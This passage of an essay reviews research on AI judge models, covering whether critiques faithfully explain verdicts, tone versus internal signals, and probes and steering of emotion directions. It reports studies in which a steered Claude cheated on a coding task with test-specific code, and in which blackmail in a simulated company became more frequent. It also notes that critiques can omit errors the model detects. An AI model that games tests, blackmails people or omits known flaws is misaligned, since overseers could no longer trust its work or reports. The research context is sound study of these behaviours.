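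Without the explanation, most judges were less stable on easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability. On hard pairs, where a single model had written all the answers, the results varied by judge. Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker judges, became 52% less stable by the paper's measure, while some of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, did as well or better without explaining. So for many judges, the critique contributes to the verdict.

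Feng and colleagues also had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced order-related reversals by 16%, which suggests that judges otherwise use somewhat different criteria for different pairs. If a judge praises brevity in one critique, the reader may not be able to tell from it that the same judge will favour detail in the next comparison.

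Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested the influence of critiques by editing them. Three open models assessed summaries and stories. Each listed the errors it found, with a comment and a severity rating from 1 to 5 for each error, and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers changed the list and had the model produce the score again. These are the shares of scores that changed in one of the two summary collections:

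| Change to the critique | Nemotron 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity ratings 2 points lower | 22% | 48% | 31% |
| Milder wording | 39% | 47% | 40% |
| Both | 56% | 86% | 55% |
| Severity ratings 2 points higher | 28% | 68% | 51% |
| Harsher wording | 44% | 60% | 33% |
| Both | 61% | 79% | 68% |
| A critical error added | 66% | 71% | 50% |

The wording of a critique can change the score even when the list of errors stays the same. Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that models respond more to how severe an error sounds than to its numerical severity rating. Their full results support this mainly for milder wording, which changed more scores than lower severity ratings did in 15 of 18 comparisons. Harsher wording changed more scores than higher severity ratings did in only 7 of 18.

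When a prompt asks for a kind critique followed by a score, the kind wording could itself raise the score, as the milder comments probably did here. A user who wants both could ask for the score first, or have the model write neutral notes, score the work, and then rephrase the notes kindly for the student.

If the critique had determined the scores, adding a critical error to it should have changed them. The added error was described as completely compromising the text, yet half of Qwen's scores for these summaries stayed the same, as did more than 56% of scores for stories. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the judge could still see the text, and a good judge should ignore an error that isn't there. The test shows that scores depend on more than the written critique, but it can't show whether the rest comes from careful reading or from something irrelevant.

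A program can avoid the problem by calculating the score from the listed errors. Terentowicz and colleagues mention one such system, TIGERScore, which adds up the penalties for each error. The list then fully explains the total, but not why the model assigned each penalty. Such scores also agree less well with human scores.

Writing an analysis first doesn't keep out an irrelevant influence either. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to analyse a summary criterion by criterion before scoring it. The random earlier score then lowered the rating by 0.63 points, compared with 0.43 under the ordinary prompt. A warning to ignore earlier scores didn't reduce the effect, which was 0.46 points. They tested only one summary, but the result shows how a critique can influence a verdict and still be unfaithful. The earlier score may have made the analysis more negative, and the negative analysis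 may then have lowered the rating. In that case the tone would be part of the cause of the lower rating, but a reader would still attribute the tone to flaws in the summary.

### Flaws that don't reach the page

A model may be able to tell that a work is flawed without writing the flaw down. Saunders and colleagues studied this gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Answering "Does this proof contain an error?" takes one word, while a useful critique must find and describe the error. A prompt that asks for two friendly sentences can widen the gap, since some of what the model could report won't fit.

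Researchers can measure the gap between the errors a model detects and the errors its critiques report by planting errors in proofs, asking the model whether each proof contains an error, and comparing its answers with its critiques. Suppose the model answers "yes" for 80 of 100 flawed proofs and 20 of 100 sound ones. If the false alarms are guesses that occur at the same rate on both sets, the model detects about (0.80 - 0.20) / (1 - 0.20) = 75% of the errors. If its critiques name the planted error in only 45 of the flawed proofs, they omit about 30 errors that the model can detect.

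Leaving out an error that lowered the score will probably also make the critique sound warmer than the score warrants, and a student who sees only the critique won't know there is anything to fix. Asking the model directly whether the work contains a serious error may recover some of the missing information.

Conversely, a critique can contain a problem that the verdict ignores. The critiques by Maeda and Lu's small model were more informative than its verdicts, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found something similar in much stronger models. The judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict, and could choose not to take a side. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence against its own conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of the 33 cases where it took a side.

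Taking a side despite contrary evidence can be reasonable if that evidence is weak. But in these cases the list gives readers something to check, which a confident, one-sided explanation would not.

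## Tone read as conviction, competence or an inner state

Some readers treat tone as evidence of the critic's confidence, competence or inner state instead of the quality of the work. These inferences make some sense when the critic is a person. For example, a friend who raves about a film probably feels strongly about it.

### Conviction

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) used VADER to study how strongly language models held their preferences. They simulated a referendum in which a model voted on behalf of each of Chicago's 77 communities. Each of the 27 transport policies on the ballot combined one of three transit fares, one of three sales tax rates and one of three fees for drivers. For each community, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the residents' income, spending and access to transport, explained its decision and ranked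 five policies. The researchers ran ten rounds of voting.

Yan and colleagues then ran VADER on the explanations to learn about "preference strength" and the "degree of conviction" behind the votes. GPT-4o's explanations were positive for every community, while nearly a third of Claude's were neutral or negative. GPT-4o's votes were also more concentrated. By the study's entropy measure, they were about as spread out as an even split among 7 policies, and Claude's as an even split among 16. Yan and colleagues suggest that tone may partly explain this difference but don't claim that one caused the other.

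The idea has something going for it. A voter who calls a policy excellent probably prefers it more strongly than one who calls it acceptable, and "excellent" is the more positive word. But a strong preference isn't the same as certainty:

| Sentence | Valence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| "This is certainly adequate." | Mildly positive | High |
| "This might be terrible." | Strongly negative | Low |

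Anyone who takes strong wording as a sign of conviction can misjudge which of two judgements was held with more conviction. VADER has no rule for "might", so it gives "This might be terrible" the same score as "This is terrible", although the first is less certain.

Concentrated votes show that the simulated communities agreed with one another, but they don't measure conviction either, because voters can be certain of their choices and still disagree.

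When Yan and colleagues added local statistics to the prompts, tone and votes didn't change together. Claude's sentiment scores moved by more than 1 point in some communities, on a scale 2 points wide, but the average driver fee in its first choices rose only from $0.55 to $0.58. GPT-4o's scores moved much less, yet its average driver fee rose from $0.51 to $0.72. These averages could hide changes in individual communities, but they don't support the idea that tone changes with preference.

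Much of the tone may come from the subject, as in critiques of essays about war. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentions the "strong public transit infrastructure" of the Loop, Chicago's central business district. The word "strong" raises the sentiment score, although it describes the neighbourhood and not the policy. Explanations for poor neighbourhoods will probably mention hardship, which lowers the score. Comparing the scores with the communities' incomes would test this.

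Asking a model for its verdict again is a more direct way to find out how settled that verdict is. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate each of a large set of answers ten times. For the most stable models, 70% to 80% of the ratings matched the model's most common rating for that answer, compared with 40% to 50% for the least stable. A reader who sees one critique can't tell which kind of model wrote it, however confident it sounds. But a model can also be consistently wrong, and some settings make a model repeat itself almost exactly.

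### Competence

Harsh critics can seem cleverer than kind ones. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested this in "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983). According to *The cruelty incentive* (2023), a blog article about her work, she edited New York Times book reviews to make them positive or negative and asked people to rate the reviewers. The abstract, quoted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, reports that people found the negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert, but less likeable. This held even when independent judges thought the positive review was better and more forceful.

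Finding a real fault usually takes more knowledge than calling a book lovely, so the inference has some basis. But that is a reason to trust specific, correct objections, whatever their tone. Critics may also have learned that negativity impresses people. *The cruelty incentive* describes an earlier article in which people gave more negative ratings when they believed their audience had higher status than they did.

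*Are Critics More Credible* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) found that consumers considered negative reviewers less credible than positive ones when they expected reviews to be positive. When they expected negative reviews, negative reviewers were not considered less credible. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amabile, because readers may expect harshness from a newspaper's book critic but not from a customer reviewing a product, and a person can seem intelligent without seeming credible.

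Neither study used AI-written critiques, and it isn't obvious which result would apply to them. Readers who are used to chatbots' praise might find a harsh critique unusually perceptive, or they might distrust it because it breaks the pattern. Researchers could present the same objections, one of them false, in a kind and a harsh version, and count how many readers accept the false one in each.

Another reason not to take a judge model's harshness for competence is that anyone can prompt a model to be harsh. The critical prompt in Qin and colleagues' study didn't make the model better at ranking papers, but the resulting reviews might still have impressed readers more.

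### How researchers look inside a model

A cold critique can look like a sign of disapproval or irritation inside the model. This idea has some basis, because models learn from human writing, in which tone often reflects the writer's state of mind. Predicting such writing well probably requires some internal representation of emotions.

Researchers can look for these representations without relying on what the model writes. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the text's emotion, from those numbers.

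Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on about 400,000 Reddit-style messages in seven categories (six emotions and neutral). With the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, the probe chose the right category for 72% of test messages, while the model itself was right for 51% when asked. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 81% and 79%. The small model's activations therefore contained information that its answers didn't reflect. However, another Qwen model assigned the labels, and they weren't always sensible. One printed example labels "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as sadness.

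The models' replies often didn't share the emotion of the message. Qwen3-4B replied joyfully to 81% of joyful messages but angrily to only 18% of angry ones, and to only 6% when instructed to stay calm. Yet probes could still detect the message's original emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply, and anger was among the emotions that stayed detectable longest.

So a model can reply calmly while its internal signal of anger is strong. But the probe detects anger in the user's message, not the model's anger about it. A judge model reading an angry essay would probably show the same signal even if it gave the essay full marks.

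### Emotion directions in Claude

Anthropic researchers went further by changing the activations to see what happened. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then calculated a direction for each one:

direction = average activations in that emotion's stories − average activations across all emotions

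They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. The more closely the model's activations line up with an emotion concept's direction, the more active that concept is. These readings depend on meaning as well as words. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, the reading for "terrified" was higher for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's output by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" direction made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely explained that this was probably coincidence. With "loving" added, it called the ability a "profound gift", and with "loving" subtracted,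 it rejected the claim more bluntly.

This is the best evidence for treating tone as a sign of an internal state, because one internal change affected both the reply's warmth and its stance. An internal change might also affect verdicts. When Claude chose between pairs of activities, adding "blissful" while it read an activity's description raised that activity's Elo rating (a score based on how often it won) by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that turns an even choice into a 77% preference. The experiment didn't involve grading, but a judge model that compares two answers makes a similar kind of choice.

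A model's wording can also fail to show its internal signals. In one programming task, Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time by writing code that worked only for the kind of list in the tests. When steered slightly toward "desperate", it cheated every time, but its text showed no clear sign of desperation. When steered away from "calm", it also cheated every time and wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A sentiment tool might have detected the agitation in that text, but it would have found nothing in the text steered toward "desperate". Steering is artificial, but the internal signal for "desperate" also rose without it as Claude's attempts failed.

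In the study, the readings just before Claude's replies correlated at 0.87 with the readings during the replies. Both are internal measurements, taken on only eight prompts, so the correlation doesn't show how well internal signals predict the tone a reader would notice.

### Hidden feelings?

Sofroniew and colleagues' work on hidden emotions doesn't show that a calm critique can hide anger. They used dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another. The directions they found were mostly active when a situation implied an emotion that nobody expressed, for example when someone said "I am not angry". When users insulted Claude, the direction for unexpressed anger was active during its calm replies, but the ordinary direction for anger wasn't.

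The directions for unexpressed emotions seem to represent the act of not showing an emotion, rather than suppressed rage. In steering experiments, adding them typically made fictional characters deny the emotion. It had little effect on how often an earlier version of Claude chose blackmail in a simulated company, whereas adding the ordinary "desperate" direction raised the rate from 22% to 72%. The researchers also found no lasting mood. Readings of the ordinary directions followed whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, though a lasting state could exist in a form that their methods missed.

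Sofroniew and colleagues call the internal patterns they found in Claude "functional emotions" because the patterns influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say this overstates the similarity. They argue that human emotions reorganise thinking, as when fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act. In their view, Claude has only learned concepts of emotions, which affect its output as any other part of the context does. They add that brain studies haven't found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, so the consistent patterns in Claude look more like concepts than emotional states.

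The argument from brain studies seems weaker. Averaging 1,200 stories produces a single direction for each emotion however much the cases vary, so the method can't show that Claude's emotional patterns are uniform. The argument about reorganised thinking is harder to answer. Goldenberg and Gross write that Claude's attention doesn't narrow, but they give no measurements. The weight a model gives to each part of the earlier text does change with the context, so researchers could test whether adding "afraid" concentrates that weight on fewer parts.

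None of this settles whether models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues leave the question open, and Goldenberg and Gross set out criteria for emotion that don't require conscious feeling.

### Internal ratings of quality

A teacher or developer would find an internal signal of quality more useful than one of emotion. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether ratings derived from such a signal are better than the ratings judge models give in their written output.

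Stated ratings often fail to separate two answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, one large Llama model gave the answer that GPT-4 preferred a higher rating in 61% of pairs, and gave both answers the same rating in another 27%. The model's probabilities can break these ties. Before it writes a rating, it assigns a probability P(i) to each possible rating i, and the weighted rating is

weighted rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

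Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 7 for both answers, but puts the other 40% on 8 for one answer and on 6 for the other. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the weighted ratings are 7.4 and 6.6.

The researchers also trained probes on the activations at the point where the rating would appear, using pairs of better and worse answers. These are averages over several benchmarks, with ties between stated ratings broken at random:

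| Judge model | Better answer chosen: stated | Weighted | Probe | Correlation with reference ratings: stated | Weighted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | not tested | 0.63 | 0.64 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | not tested | 0.61 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

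Internal ratings were usually better for choosing between two answers, probably in large part because they rarely tie. They were no better at matching the reference ratings of single answers, and on that task the probes did worse than the stated ratings. Qwen3 14B's weighted ratings were worse than its stated ones at both tasks, so a model's internal ratings are not always more accurate than the ratings it states.

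A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain information about quality. The model may not have used that information for its verdict.

### If tone matched the internal signal

Suppose researchers found that critiques with a stronger "loving" signal in the model's activations also had higher sentiment scores. This would be unsurprising, since the activations produce the words. It would suggest that the signal helps predict tone, and steering could show that the signal also influences tone. It wouldn't show that the model thought well of the essay, because an instruction to be kind could raise both the signal and the score.

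Training can also shift an internal signal regardless of the work being critiqued. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant. Readings for "exuberant" and "spiteful" fell, while those for "reflective" and "gloomy" rose. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (correlation 0.90).

A match between tone and an internal rating of quality would be more interesting, but would need the same check. Researchers could have a judge model read the same essay in two runs, then ask for a kind critique in one and a harsh critique in the other, and take the probe's rating just before the model gives its score. If the tone changed but the probe's rating and the score didn't, the tone would be a matter of style. If the rating and the score also fell in the harsh run, the instruction would have changed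 more than the wording.
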